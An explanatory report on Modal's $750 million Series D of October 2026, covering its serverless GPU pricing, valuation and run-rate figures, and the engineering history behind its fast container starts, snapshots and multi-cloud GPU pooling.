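# Modal's $750 million funding round of October 2026

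## What Modal sells and what the October 2026 announcement said

Modal is a New York company that rents computing power to developers who build software with AI models. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $750 million in a Series D funding round led by the venture capital firm Accel. Erik Bernhardsson (2026), Modal's chief executive and co-founder, wrote in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* that the company had recently passed $1 billion in annualized run rate, a measure of the current pace of revenue. Deutscher (2026) reported the same day in *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* that the round valued the company at $15.75 billion, more than triple its value in May.

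### One customer's job

Developers train and run most AI models on chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. For example, a developer whose app turns voice recordings into text might need to run a speech model on hundreds of recordings on a Monday morning and almost none at night. If the developer rented a GPU around the clock, they would also pay for the night, when it would be mostly idle.

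To use Modal, a developer writes an ordinary Python function and adds one line above it, such as `@app.function(gpu="H100")`. That line registers the function with Modal and requests an H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. A few more lines list the software libraries the function needs and the storage that holds the model. The function hasn't run yet, so the developer owes nothing for computing.

When a user uploads a recording, the app calls the function much as if it were on the same computer. Modal's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, then looks for an idle H100. By default it can choose one anywhere in a pool that, according to Modal's *Cloud infrastructure designed for AI workloads*, spans more than 20 clouds and 100 regions. A customer who must keep the work in Europe, for example, can restrict the search by region, for 1.15 to 1.75 times the base price. Modal then starts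 a container on the chosen machine, which is a program packaged with the files it needs and run separately from other programs there.

The container boots in less than a second, according to Modal's documentation. Loading the model takes longer because its weights, the numbers set during training, can fill many gigabytes. Modal queues the recording until the weights are loaded and the container can start transcribing. The cold start is the time between the request for new capacity and the moment the program running on it can do useful work.

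Once the first recording is done, the container stays up for a while so that the next one can start right away. If recordings arrive faster than one container can process them, Modal starts more. It shuts down idle containers as fewer recordings arrive, and if the recordings stop, the number falls to zero. If a container fails partway through a recording, for instance because Modal loses the machine to a higher-priority user, Modal processes the recording again. This is why its documentation advises developers to write functions that can safely run twice.

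Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product*, its price list as of early December 2026, lists an H100 at $0.001192 a second, or about $4.29 an hour. Five minutes of transcription would cost about 36 cents, plus smaller charges for ordinary processors and memory. Modal promises on the same page that customers never pay for idle resources. This is true for a function allowed to scale down to zero containers, but a developer who can't accept cold starts can have Modal keep spare containers running, and pays for them even while they are idle.

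In serverless computing, the provider starts and stops the machines, and the customer pays by the second of use. An hour of serverless GPU time usually costs more than an hour on a reserved GPU, so whether it saves money depends on how much the customer's workload varies. Modal gives the example of a customer who would have to reserve 75 GPUs but uses 50 on average. Reserving 75 GPUs for a day at $3 an hour each would cost $5,400. Paying Modal for an average of 50 at $3.95 an hour each would cost $4,740, or 12% less.

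Modal's current price for an H100 is $4.29, higher than the $3.95 used here. At $4.29 the same day costs about $5,150, and the saving shrinks to under 5%. Serverless is cheaper when a customer's average use, as a share of the capacity it would otherwise reserve, is below the reserved price divided by the serverless price. With a reserved price of $3 and a serverless price of $4.29, that threshold is 70%. The transcription app, idle all night, is probably far below it. A company that keeps its GPUs busy day and night is above it and would pay less by reserving.

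### Inference, sandboxes and training

Modal sells this machinery as three product lines, and the transcription app belongs to the first, inference. Modal's *Production inference from endpoint to engine* describes ways to buy inference that differ in how much of the work Modal does. Customers who do the most themselves bring their own code and model, like the developer above. Others have Modal run a dedicated endpoint, an address where their app sends requests to a model that they have picked or supplied and Modal operates. Customers can also use a ready-made open model, whose weights anyone may download, and pay by the token. Tokens are the short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that language models read and write.

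Buying inference this way makes the most sense when nobody can predict demand. Bernhardsson gives the example of Jev, a TypeSafe AI product that served a trillion tokens on Modal in its first three days. That averages almost four million tokens a second, and Jev had no past traffic on which to base a reservation.

Sandboxes, the second product line, are isolated containers created on demand to run untrusted code. A developer knows in advance what an ordinary function's container will execute, whereas a sandbox is created first and then receives code from the developer's program. That code most often comes from an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps and writes and runs programs along the way. If the code is broken or malicious, the isolation is supposed to confine the damage to the temporary container. Deutscher notes that sandboxes already bring in nearly a third of Modal's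 revenue.

Modal's *Trusted infrastructure for untrusted agents* lists a processor core for sandboxes at $0.1419 an hour, three times the rate for an ordinary function. At the higher rate, Modal will not preempt the container, meaning stop it partway to free the machine. This matters more for an agent than for a transcription, since a half-finished task with many steps is harder to run again from the start. Each second, Modal charges for the larger of what the customer reserved and what the code used, so a sandbox that mostly waits costs little.

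The third line is training. Modal's *Infrastructure for training* covers data preparation, which Modal can spread over hundreds of containers, and fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Customers can fine-tune on one GPU or on a cluster of linked machines. Modal also sells reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.

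A customer who trains a coding model by reinforcement learning uses all three product lines at once. Running the model to produce attempts is inference. Each attempt is untrusted code and runs in its own sandbox. In Modal's sample program, an attempt scores one point if it finishes within 30 seconds without an error, and zero otherwise. The scores go to the GPUs that do the training. Modal runs these as separate services that scale independently, so a backlog of code to test doesn't have to tie up more training GPUs.

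### Between the bare machine and the finished model

Instead of using Modal, a developer who needs somewhere to run a model can rent a whole machine from a firm such as CoreWeave. CoreWeave's *Bare Metal Servers* come without the layer of software that cloud providers often use to split a machine among several customers. Nearly all of CoreWeave's customers take full machines, usually with eight GPUs each, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds. In early December 2026, CoreWeave listed a machine with eight H100s at $64.56 an hour on demand. The customer pays for the whole machine even when it is idle, and has to supply or configure the software that assigns work to it.

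That comes to $8.07 per GPU, against $4.29 at Modal, even though Modal rents its machines from other companies. These list prices are a poor guide, partly because CoreWeave's includes the machine's processors, memory and storage, while Modal charges for processors and memory separately. Eight H100s from Modal, with as many processor cores and as much memory as CoreWeave provides, would cost about $54 an hour, and Modal could preempt the work. CoreWeave also describes its on-demand machines as meant for extra work outside long-term commitments, so large customers may not pay the list price.

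Firms at the other end sell access to a finished model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2, so a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 12 cents. The customer doesn't choose a GPU or manage cold starts, but can't download the model's weights and run them elsewhere.

Modal's main business sits between those of Anthropic and CoreWeave. Its customers choose the model and write the code, and Modal manages the machines. The businesses overlap somewhat. When Modal sells an open model by the token, it charges the same way Anthropic does, though the customer could also run that model elsewhere. CoreWeave also lists prices for single GPUs used for inference. Because Modal is in the middle, it has to pay the owners of the machines and persuade developers that its software is worth using instead of renting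 the same machines directly.

### What a funding round prices

Young companies that spend more than they earn, or want to grow faster than their earnings allow, sell new shares to venture capital firms in rounds. The earliest is usually a seed round, followed by Series A, B, C and D. The letter indicates little about a round's size. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and normally puts in a large part of the money. The other investors join on the same terms.

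The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Modal's last three rounds all have a published post-money valuation. Akshat Bubna, Modal's other co-founder and its chief technology officer, gave $1.1 billion for the Series B of September 2025, which Lux Capital led (Bubna (2025), in *Announcing our $87M Series B*). Modal (2026) reported raising $355 million at $4.65 billion in the Series C of May 2026, which General Catalyst and Redpoint jointly led. Writing in the Swedish business press, Colliander (2026) specified in *Ex-Spotify-svensken* that October's $15.75 billion is also post-money.

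The pre-money valuation in October was therefore $15 billion. If all of the $750 million went into new shares, the investors bought 750/15,750 of the company, or 4.8%. The headline valuation of $15.75 billion comes from applying the share price that this small group of buyers agreed on to all of Modal's shares.

Investors actually paid this price, but it is weaker evidence of what the company is worth than a listed company's market value. Thousands of people trade a listed company's shares every day, and anyone who thinks the shares are overpriced can sell them or bet against them. In a private round, people who think the price is too high stay out, so the price doesn't reflect their view. Venture investors also tend to buy preferred shares, which typically entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold at a low price. Multiplying the price of a preferred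 share by the total number of shares can therefore overstate the company's value.

### Annualized run rate

The $1 billion in the announcement is an annualized run rate, which takes the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, and scales it up to a year. If a company takes in $1 million in January, $2 million in February, and so on up to $12 million in December, its run rate at the end of the year is twelve times $12 million, or $144 million, while its revenue for the year is $78 million. Both numbers are correct, and they differ only because monthly revenue grew during the year.

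If Modal calculated its $1 billion run rate by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, it took in about $83 million that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, wrote that the company "now earns more than $1 billion in revenue a year", which will be true if the pace holds for twelve months. It can't be true of the twelve months before October if Modal grew more than fifteenfold over them, as Bernhardsson wrote. Colliander more carefully described the figure as a projected pace reported by the company, not audited annual revenue.

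Run rates come from subscription businesses, where a customer who paid this month has often committed to the next eleven. Modal mostly bills for seconds of computing already used. Of its two standard plans, the larger costs $250 a month plus computing and the smaller charges for computing alone, so customers on either can cut their spending to almost nothing within a month. Large customers negotiate their own terms, and how reliable the $1 billion run rate is depends on how many of them have committed to keep buying.

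## 2021 to 2025: building a system that starts programs in seconds

Erik Bernhardsson spent seven years at Spotify, where he built the music recommendation system, and then six as chief technology officer of Better.com, a financial technology company. He left during the pandemic and founded Modal in January 2021, according to Gupta's *Modal*, a company profile from Contrary Research. Akshat Bubna, an early engineer at Scale AI, joined as co-founder that August. The two had spoken only a few times before Bubna quit his job and moved across the country to New York.

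Bernhardsson first wanted to build a better version of Luigi, a tool he had written at Spotify for scheduling data jobs. He dropped that plan because, as he explained in Amplify Partners' *Solving Technical Problems To Help AI Teams Move Up The Stack* (2025), a scheduler is only as good as the system that runs the code. In *What I have been working on* (2022), Bernhardsson complained that programmers could see the result of a code change at once on a laptop, but to run the same change in the cloud they had to build a container, upload it, start the job and download the logs. This took anywhere from a few minutes to hours, and he wanted it to take a second.

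Modal's fast starts began as a convenience for programmers and only later became valuable for running AI models in production. For a while, it seemed the company might not last that long. By Gupta's account, the founders went a year without customers and another six months without revenue. Bernhardsson paid for much of the work himself and drew no salary. In General Catalyst's *AI Infra Obsessed With the Developer Experience* (2026), an interview by one of Modal's investors, he recalled being "basically broke".

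When Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, came out in 2022, people went looking for GPUs to run it on, and Modal already had them. Bubna said in Latent Space's *Why AI Infrastructure must evolve for Agent Experience* that the company had added GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared, without expecting much from them. Image generation suited Modal's design because a request is a short piece of text, the GPU does a lot of arithmetic, and the result is one small file. Nothing has to stay on the machine between requests, so Modal can shut it down at any time.

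Bernhardsson recalls monthly revenue of about $100 in September 2022, $1,000 in October, $5,000 in November and $30,000 in January 2023. Early that year Modal's first major customer, Mage, moved most of its traffic over, and revenue reached $50,000 a month. He set an alarm for the middle of the night to check on Mage's GPUs, but kept waking up without it.

### Why Modal didn't use Docker and Kubernetes

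Most companies that run containers in the cloud use Docker and Kubernetes, which are both free. Docker packages a program with its files into an image and starts containers from it. Kubernetes assigns containers to the machines in a cluster. Several people, including venture capitalists, told Bernhardsson he was nuts to replace these tools with his own software.

Bernhardsson complained that Docker moves too much data. A developer uploads a whole image, and every new machine downloads all of it before the program can start. Most images are several gigabytes, and he estimated in Latent Space's *Truly Serverless Infra for AI Engineers* (2024) that programs never read 99% of that data, such as time zone information for Uzbekistan.

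Bubna describes Kubernetes as designed for web servers, whose traffic rises and falls slowly, whereas the data teams Modal had in mind might want a hundred containers for ten minutes and then none. These teams also needed GPUs and unusual combinations of software libraries, which the engineers running a company's Kubernetes cluster were often reluctant to support. In slides for a 2023 talk, Bernhardsson asked whether it had been dumb to build everything in-house and answered "Maybe?" But he thought that adapting Kubernetes would have been too much work, and that AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless service, was too expensive and limited.

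At first, Bernhardsson kept one piece of Docker, a small program named runc that starts containers and needs only a folder of files and some settings. He gave runc a folder whose contents were still on another computer, and wrote a file system that fetched them over the network. Even this crude version could start code in the cloud within a second or two. By December 2022, a team of seven had built its own container runner, image builder and file system, mostly in the programming language Rust.

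### Four waits in a row

Starting an inference server, the program that holds a language model in GPU memory and responds to requests, is much harder than starting a small script. *How we achieved truly serverless GPUs* (Frye, Belotti and Bubna, 2026) divides this startup, known as a cold start, into four steps and estimates how long each takes on an ordinary cloud without special preparation.

The developer first has to rent a machine and check that its GPUs work, which takes minutes to tens of minutes. Loading the container's files onto the machine takes minutes more. The program then starts on the CPU, the machine's ordinary processor, and takes tens of seconds to load libraries. Finally, it copies the model's weights into GPU memory and compiles code for that particular chip, which takes another few minutes to tens of minutes. The total can exceed 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

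A company with steady traffic can tolerate slow server startup. But if traffic doubles within a minute, the new servers are ready long after users have given up, so the company has to reserve enough GPUs for its peak and pay for them even when they are idle. Frye and colleagues measure this with GPU allocation utilization, the GPU-seconds spent running application code divided by the GPU-seconds paid for. They put it at 10% to 20% for many companies. That estimate comes from a firm that sells a solution to the problem, but they also cite a 2024 industry survey in which most organizations stayed below 70% even at peak demand.

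Modal, which rents the machines, has the same problem on a larger scale. A container that takes five minutes to start ties up a GPU for that time without doing any useful work.

Modal avoids most of the first wait by keeping a small buffer of idle GPUs that have already passed their checks. It shortened the other three by changing how a container gets its files and by saving programs that have already started.

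### Reading files only when a program needs them

*Fast, lazy container loading in Modal.com* (Modal, 2024) describes how Docker and Kubernetes load a large image on a fresh machine. The machine downloads the image as several compressed archives at about 2 GiB a second (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). It then decompresses them on a single processor thread at around 80 MiB a second, a twenty-fifth of the download speed. Decompressing an image that takes up 8 GB unpacked takes about a minute. The machine still has to write all the files to disk before the container can start.

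Modal instead loads an index, which lists every file in the image with its size, permissions and a pointer to where its contents are stored. The index is about 5 MB and loads in 100 milliseconds or less. Two milliseconds later, the container has what looks like a complete file system and can start. Modal's software looks up the pointer and fetches a file's contents only when a program opens that file.

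Research outside Modal supports this reasoning. *CoFS* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from 2016 in which downloading images took 76% of container start-up time, while programs read only 6.4% of the downloaded data. *Seekable OCI* (Thompson, Mesard and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most of the start-up time in Kubernetes to downloading images.

Lazy loading makes a program wait for each file as it opens it. Lu (2024), in *How Modal speeds up container launches in the cloud*, counted more than 4,000 file operations when Python loads scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library. These would take about 8 seconds over a fast network drive, at 2 milliseconds each, and almost 14 minutes if every one had to go to a cloud provider's bulk storage, at 200 milliseconds each.

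Modal therefore keeps copies in several places, and a read goes to the fastest one that has the file. These are the figures it published in 2024:

| Where the contents are | Delay before data arrives | Throughput | Storage cost per GiB per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's memory | 1–100 nanoseconds | 10–40 GiB/s | $2.00 |
| The worker's solid-state drive | 100 microseconds | 4 GiB/s | $0.10 |
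| A cache server in the same data-center zone | 1 millisecond | 10 GiB/s | $0.15 |
| A regional content delivery network | 100 milliseconds | 3–10 GiB/s | not published |
| Bulk ("blob") storage | 200 milliseconds | 3–10 GiB/s | $0.015 |

Throughput varies by a factor of about ten from top to bottom, while the delay varies by a factor of at least two million. Distant storage therefore works well for one large file but very poorly for thousands of small ones. Memory handles both quickly but costs over a hundred times as much as bulk storage, so Modal can afford to keep only the most popular files there.

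To fit more into that space, Modal stores each file under a hash, a short identifier computed from its contents. If two customers' images contain the same file, the hash is the same, so Modal needs only one cached copy. Modal calls this content-addressed storage. Docker can also reuse data between images, but only in whole layers, the archives that make up an image. If two layers differ even slightly, Docker downloads both in full, though they may share thousands of files. Modal found more than 8,700 files in common between images for different AI frameworks.

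A large provider has an advantage over a small one because its customers share cached files. When one customer's program loads PyTorch, a library that many AI programs use, the files stay in that worker's cache for the next customer. *GPU Memory Snapshots* (Capelo and Weld, 2025) reports that loading from these caches is usually three to five times as fast as downloading the files.

Much of the remaining work was tuning. Linux normally reads 128 KB ahead of what a program has asked for, in case it needs the next part of the file too. Modal raised this to 32 MB so that each slow request would fetch much more data. It once shipped a version set to 1 GB, which it says was disastrous for latency. The tuning raised the read speed for a single file from 800 MB to about 2.5 GiB a second. The 512 MiB weights file of BERT, an older language model, had taken almost a second to load and now took 200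 milliseconds from a local drive.

Modal built the file system with FUSE, a part of Linux that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. That was easier than changing the operating system, but each file operation has to pass through Modal's program, which adds overhead. Wang and colleagues list this overhead among the key limitations of FUSE-based loaders. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that it slows programs that make many tiny reads, but say it matters less for the large reads that dominate container loading.

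All this cuts about a minute from the startup of an inference server that would otherwise take several minutes. AWS Lambda also loads containers lazily, as does the system that Thompson and colleagues describe, which adds an index to standard images so its users can keep Docker's format.

### gVisor's emulated kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs have to go through it to open a file, use the network or get memory, and each such request is a system call. Ordinary containers on the same machine share one Linux kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in it may be able to escape its container and reach the others. Modal runs code from many unrelated customers on the same machines and can't check all of it.

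Modal therefore replaced runc with gVisor, an open-source container runner from Google. gVisor intercepts a container's system calls and handles them with its own kernel, which emulates part of Linux and runs as an ordinary program. An attacker inside the container would have to get through gVisor before reaching the real kernel. Frye and colleagues say that gVisor's smaller set of functions automatically protected against CopyFail, a Linux flaw found in 2026. The same isolation later let Modal sell sandboxes for code written by AI agents.

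gVisor also makes it easier to save a running program. A program in progress consists of the contents of its memory, the current position of each of its threads, and a list of open files and connections. Anyone who can record all of that and recreate it elsewhere can continue the program from the same point. With ordinary containers, the software that takes the snapshot has to collect this information from the host machine's kernel. In gVisor most of it is already in the emulated kernel, a program whose developers can add whatever code they need for saving and restoring. Belotti (2025), in *Memory Snapshots*, counted at least eighteen gVisor components with such code.

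Saving a container's ordinary memory leaves out everything on the GPU, because gVisor passes requests to the GPU's real driver, the software that controls the chip, instead of emulating it.

### January 2025: snapshots of ordinary memory

The first snapshots Modal released had this gap. Bernhardsson told Latent Space in February 2024 that his team had recently got them working, and Modal announced them in January 2025.

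They shorten the third wait, in which the program starts on the CPU. In Python, the line `import torch` loads PyTorch and triggers 26,000 system calls. Most of them happen one after another, and many take the detour through Modal's file system. Lazy loading can't help much because the program needs these files.

Modal lets the program go through this once, then freezes it just before it would accept its first request and saves its state. Most of that state is a single file of memory contents, between 100 MiB and 10 GiB. Later containers load that file and continue from there. They can resume before the whole file has loaded, because gVisor first fetches the parts the program is trying to use and loads the rest in the background.

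Belotti reports that a program that only imports PyTorch used to take about 5 seconds to start, and took a median of 1.05 seconds from a snapshot. Stable Diffusion's startup time fell from about 13 seconds to 3.5. Across Modal's workloads, startup became about 2.5 times as fast.

Because Modal rents from many clouds, its workers have different processors, and a snapshot from one may not run on another. PyTorch, for instance, may choose instructions at startup that the current processor supports. One type of Amazon machine lacks the instruction `pclmulqdq`, so a restored program that tried to use it there could crash. According to *Memory Snapshots*, a page of Modal's documentation, a function that runs only on CPUs needs around six snapshots to cover all the workers, and one that uses a particular GPU needs two or three. Modal makes snapshots as they are needed and discards them whenever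 the developer deploys new code, so the first few starts after an update are still slow.

Restoring the same state repeatedly can also break a program. If the program picked a random number before the snapshot, every restored copy has the same number, which is a problem if it was supposed to be a unique identifier. Network connections don't survive a restore. If a restore fails, Modal starts the container the ordinary way.

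### July 2025: snapshots of the GPU

A language model server spends the largest part of its start-up time on the GPU. Some of that time goes to loading weights, and much of the rest to preparation by the inference engine, the software that runs the model. One popular engine, vLLM, compiles the model into code for the specific GPU and records long sequences of GPU operations to replay them quickly. Each of these tasks takes tens of seconds to minutes. The results are small, but they contain many references to specific memory addresses, which makes them hard to save as ordinary files.

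Before July 2025, a developer could work around part of this by loading the weights into ordinary memory, taking the snapshot, and copying the weights to the GPU after each restore. For a small text-search model in Modal's documentation, this cut the startup time from about 6 seconds to 2. But the compilation still had to run at every start.

Nvidia then added functions to its driver for saving and restoring a GPU's state, and Modal combined them with gVisor's snapshots. In the procedure Capelo and Weld describe, Modal finds every process using the GPU, locks each one so that it can't start new GPU work, and waits for running work to finish. The driver then copies the GPU's memory and state into the machine's ordinary memory, where gVisor can save them, and releases the GPU. To restore the program, Modal reverses these steps, which also brings back the compiled code.

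Modal has published start-up times for several models. Capelo and Weld report the fastest starts observed. Modal (2025) gives a median for Ministral 3, a small language model, and Frye and colleagues give averages for Qwen 3 in two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang.

| Model | Without GPU snapshot | With GPU snapshot | Statistic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (speech recognition) | 20 s | 2 s | fastest | Capelo and Weld |
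| ViT (image recognition) | 8.5 s, with a CPU snapshot | 2.25 s | fastest | Capelo and Weld |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B in vLLM | 45 s | 5 s | fastest | Capelo and Weld |
| Ministral 3 3B in vLLM | about 118 s | about 12 s | median | Modal |
| Qwen 3 0.6B in vLLM | 95.7 s | 13.8 s | average | Frye and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 0.6B in SGLang | 83.7 s | 17.5 s | average | Frye and colleagues |

The averages are the best guide to what a customer would experience because they come from more than ten thousand cold starts and include any time spent waiting for a machine. Although the two small Qwen models are about the same size, the average start from a snapshot took almost three times as long as the fastest one. The proportional gain differs less between the fastest and average starts, and is five- to sevenfold on average.

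GPU snapshots work mainly for small models like these. A large model needs several GPUs, with a process for each, and the processes constantly exchange data. If one freezes for a snapshot, the others may wait for it forever. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on another way to speed up these starts, adds that Nvidia's driver couldn't yet save memory shared between processes, which inference across several GPUs relies on. Modal's customers therefore use GPU snapshots mostly for models between a few gigabytes and a few tens of gigabytes, such as those for speech or for extracting data from documents. Newer drivers may change this, and Nvidia's documentation already names a driver version for testing snapshots with several GPUs.

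Snapshots also don't speed up the loading of weights, which have to be copied from storage to the GPU either way. Modal loads them at a few gigabytes a second. At 3 GB a second, loading a model's 500 GB of weights would take almost three minutes, and a snapshot might even make the model start more slowly.

Most programs need some changes before they can use GPU snapshots. With vLLM, for example, it works best to first move the weights off the GPU and discard the large, still empty block of memory that the engine has reserved for processing text. Modal's documentation still labels GPU snapshots an alpha (early) feature, but from February to April 2026 the company restored about 15 million containers from them, and about 35 million more from CPU snapshots, for a few hundred organizations.

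### From 2,000 seconds to 50

In May 2026 Frye and colleagues published the combined result. An inference server that would take more than 2,000 seconds to start on an ordinary cloud starts in about 50 on Modal.

More than four-fifths of the 1,950 seconds saved come from the buffer of idle GPUs. By Modal's figures, a server that already has a machine and uses the lazy file system, but no snapshots, takes about 300 seconds to start. Snapshots cut this to 50 seconds, and the file system saves about 60, which leaves roughly 1,640 seconds saved by the buffer. Any company can avoid the wait for a machine by paying for spare ones. Compared with a company that already does, Modal would be about seven times as fast.

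A sevenfold gain is still valuable. Reducto, which extracts data from documents, sometimes has to process a new customer's entire archive within tens of minutes, so it spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of GPUs. GPU snapshots cut its cold starts from about 70 seconds to 12, which saves about 16 GPU-hours each time a thousand GPUs start.

Modal made all these measurements itself, on its own platform. The independent evidence comes from tests of the same software and techniques elsewhere. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) timed vLLM's start-up with 22 models, leaving out the container, remote storage and the network. A model with 3 billion parameters took 20.3 seconds to start on an H100. Loading the weights took only about a second, because they were already in the machine's memory. Most of the remaining time went on the kind of preparation that a snapshot can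 skip.

That supports Modal's explanation of why snapshots help, but also suggests that the benefit could shrink. vLLM's start-up time varied more than fourfold over nine releases in a year and a half, and halved between two consecutive versions. As engines start faster from scratch, a snapshot has less work to save.

Nvidia's figures are close to Modal's. Its *Snapshotting GPU Workers* reports about a minute for an ordinary start and about 10 seconds for a restore, but warns that the time depends on the storage and the GPU. Nvidia's system uses the same driver functions and runs on Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* describes a similar feature of Google's Kubernetes service and recommends it for AI inference.

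Modal's start times are therefore plausible, and by 2026 the techniques behind them were available elsewhere. Developers who stayed with Kubernetes could use lazy loading and snapshots there, though they still had to find the GPUs. Bernhardsson told General Catalyst that a startup should ideally spend one to two years building something hard, since anyone can copy what takes two months. Modal spent about one to two years on its file system and container runner before it had revenue.

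## 2023 to 2025: renting GPUs from many clouds, and the first funding rounds

Because containers start quickly, Modal can shut down a customer's container when requests stop and give the GPU to another customer seconds later. But Modal pays a cloud provider for that GPU even when no one is using it. As its customers began to run AI models in production, Modal had to work out how many machines to rent, from which clouds, and how many to leave idle.

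### Paying for the peak

Frye and colleagues imagine an inference service whose owner reserves 140 GPUs, enough for its busiest moments, and leaves most of them idle most of the time. If the service uses 42 GPUs on average, its GPU allocation utilization, the share of paid GPU time spent running its code, is 42/140, or 30%.

Reserving 140 GPUs at $3 an hour each costs the owner $420 an hour, or $10 for every GPU-hour the service uses. Modal charges $4.29 an hour for an H100. The owner could reserve fewer GPUs, but users would then wait or get errors at the busiest times.

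Some of this idle capacity is unavoidable for a single service, even if its popularity never changes. Modal's *The future of AI needs more flexible GPU capacity* (2024) gives the example of a service that receives an average of one request a second and needs a GPU for ten seconds to handle each, so an average of ten requests are in progress at once. If the requests arrived exactly one second apart, ten GPUs would be enough.

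Real requests arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random and independently of each other (a Poisson process), more than 12 are in progress about 21% of the time and more than 15 about 5% of the time. Modal recommends 12 to 15 GPUs for this service and puts the resulting utilization at 60% to 75%, but ten busy GPUs out of 12 to 15 is 67% to 83%.

Most services are also busier by day than by night, which by Modal's estimate pushes utilization below 50%. Demand varies over the week too, and jumps when a post about the service goes viral. A startup that reserves GPUs for three years has to guess these changes in advance.

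Companies can instead rent and return GPUs as demand changes, which works for much of the variation. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on sharing GPU memory, examined a record of language model traffic in which the request rate typically changed by a factor of only 1.25 from one five-minute interval to the next. Sharper rises are harder to follow because a new copy of a model takes minutes to start. Companies therefore aim to keep enough spare GPU capacity to handle those rises, and one platform's default target is to keep GPUs 60% busy. Modal is most useful to companies whose demand jumps within a minute or two, and less useful to those whose demand just rises every morning.

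Surveys suggest that many companies leave GPUs idle, although the firms that publish them sell software to fix the problem. In ClearML's 2024 survey, *Unveiling Future Landscapes, Key Insights, and Business Benchmarks*, which Frye and colleagues cite, 15% of respondents said they used less than half of their GPUs at peak times, and another 53% said they used 51% to 70%. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that Cast AI found an average GPU utilization of 5% across tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters.

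Part of the gap may come from different definitions. GPU allocation utilization counts a GPU as used whenever a customer's program is running on it, even if the chip is waiting for data. Nvidia's monitoring tool counts only time when the chip is executing something. An even stricter measure compares the arithmetic a model needed with the most the chip could have done in that time. Modal can raise allocation utilization by taking GPUs away from customers who have stopped using them, but this doesn't help when a running program barely uses its GPU.

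### Why many customers need fewer GPUs together

A hundred services like the one above, each averaging ten requests in progress, would need 1,500 GPUs if each had its own 15. If they shared a pool, they would average 1,000 requests in progress between them, and the total would seldom be far from that as long as the services were independent of each other. A pool of about 1,050 GPUs would run short only 5% of the time, as often as each service would with its own 15. Sharing therefore raises utilization from 67% to 95%.

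Pooling works because one service is often busy while another is quiet. When the number of customers grows a hundredfold, average demand also grows a hundredfold, but its typical random fluctuation grows only tenfold, the square root of a hundred. Spare capacity can therefore shrink from 50% of average demand to about 5%.

*Surprising Scalability of Multitenancy* (Brooker, 2023) applies the same square-root rule to AWS Lambda. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, observes that a provider's revenue follows average use while its costs follow peak use, so narrowing the gap between average and peak makes the business more profitable. Real customers' use also spikes much higher than a Poisson process would produce, so they have more to gain from sharing.

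*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many GPUs pooling could save in Alibaba's cloud service for running AI models, which had about 30,000 GPUs and 779 models. The least popular 94% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs. Moving a few dozen models to a shared pool cut the number of GPUs they needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213.

Modal couldn't expect to save that much by the same route. Alibaba's system switches a GPU between models in the middle of their answers, after a few tokens of each, while Modal normally gives a container the whole GPU until it has finished. Xiang and colleagues derive a formula for what the coarser kind of sharing can achieve. If M models each receive λ requests a second at random, and a request takes T seconds, the expected number of models that are busy at any moment is

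M × (1 − e^(−λT)).

For 100 models that each get a request about every 27 seconds and take about 17 seconds to answer it, this comes to about 47. A provider that gave each busy model its own GPU would need roughly 47 GPUs on average instead of 100, plus some for fluctuations and for the time models take to load. That is a large saving, but most of these models are rarely idle long enough to free up a GPU.

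### When everyone peaks together

The square-root rule holds only if customers are busy at unrelated times. Suppose the hundred services all have users in the same country, and each has 20 requests in progress by day and none at night. Average demand is still 1,000 GPUs, but the pool now needs about 2,070 during the day, and utilization over 24 hours falls to 48%. Pooling smooths out random variation but not the daily cycle. If half the services had their users on the other side of the world, 1,050 GPUs would again be enough.

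Gavra (2026), in *The Mathematics of Multi-Tenancy*, simulated how the ratio of a provider's peak demand to its average changes as it adds customers. With independent customers, the provider needed about 200 to keep its peak within twice its average. When part of each customer's demand followed a shared pattern, adding customers eventually stopped lowering the ratio. Gavra, who had worked on very large systems at LinkedIn and Confluent, never saw demand flatten out as neatly as the theory predicts.

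Amazon has a huge variety of customers, while Modal's are mostly companies that build with AI. Brooker warns that customers from the same industry can to some extent behave like a single customer. *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud* is more encouraging, since it found few customers whose use rose and fell closely with everyone else's. But it studied ordinary cloud computing, where large hourly or daily swings were very rare even for individual customers, so it may not apply to AI inference.

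Besides chatbots and transcription, though, Modal's customers run protein folding, weather forecasting and other large jobs that may not be tied to office hours. In 2024 Modal was also considering discounts for jobs that could wait until demand was low. Since it rents many of its machines for less than a day, it can return some each night, which a company that owns its GPUs can't do.

Weinman (2012) points out in *Cloudonomics* that even unrelated customers occasionally peak at the same time. A provider that guaranteed every customer its maximum at all times would need enough capacity to cover all the peaks at once, and would save nothing by pooling. Modal's business depends on accepting a small risk that it will run short, and on finding more GPUs quickly when it does.

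### Five clouds and a buffer

*Modal Labs solves AI compute snags for developers with OCI AI Infrastructure*, a page promoting Oracle's cloud, quotes Bernhardsson as saying that Modal struggled to get reliable Nvidia GPUs at scale before it became an Oracle customer. Seetharaman (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Modal Labs valued at $4.65 billion as AI coding takes off* that by 2025 Modal was renting GPUs from five cloud companies.

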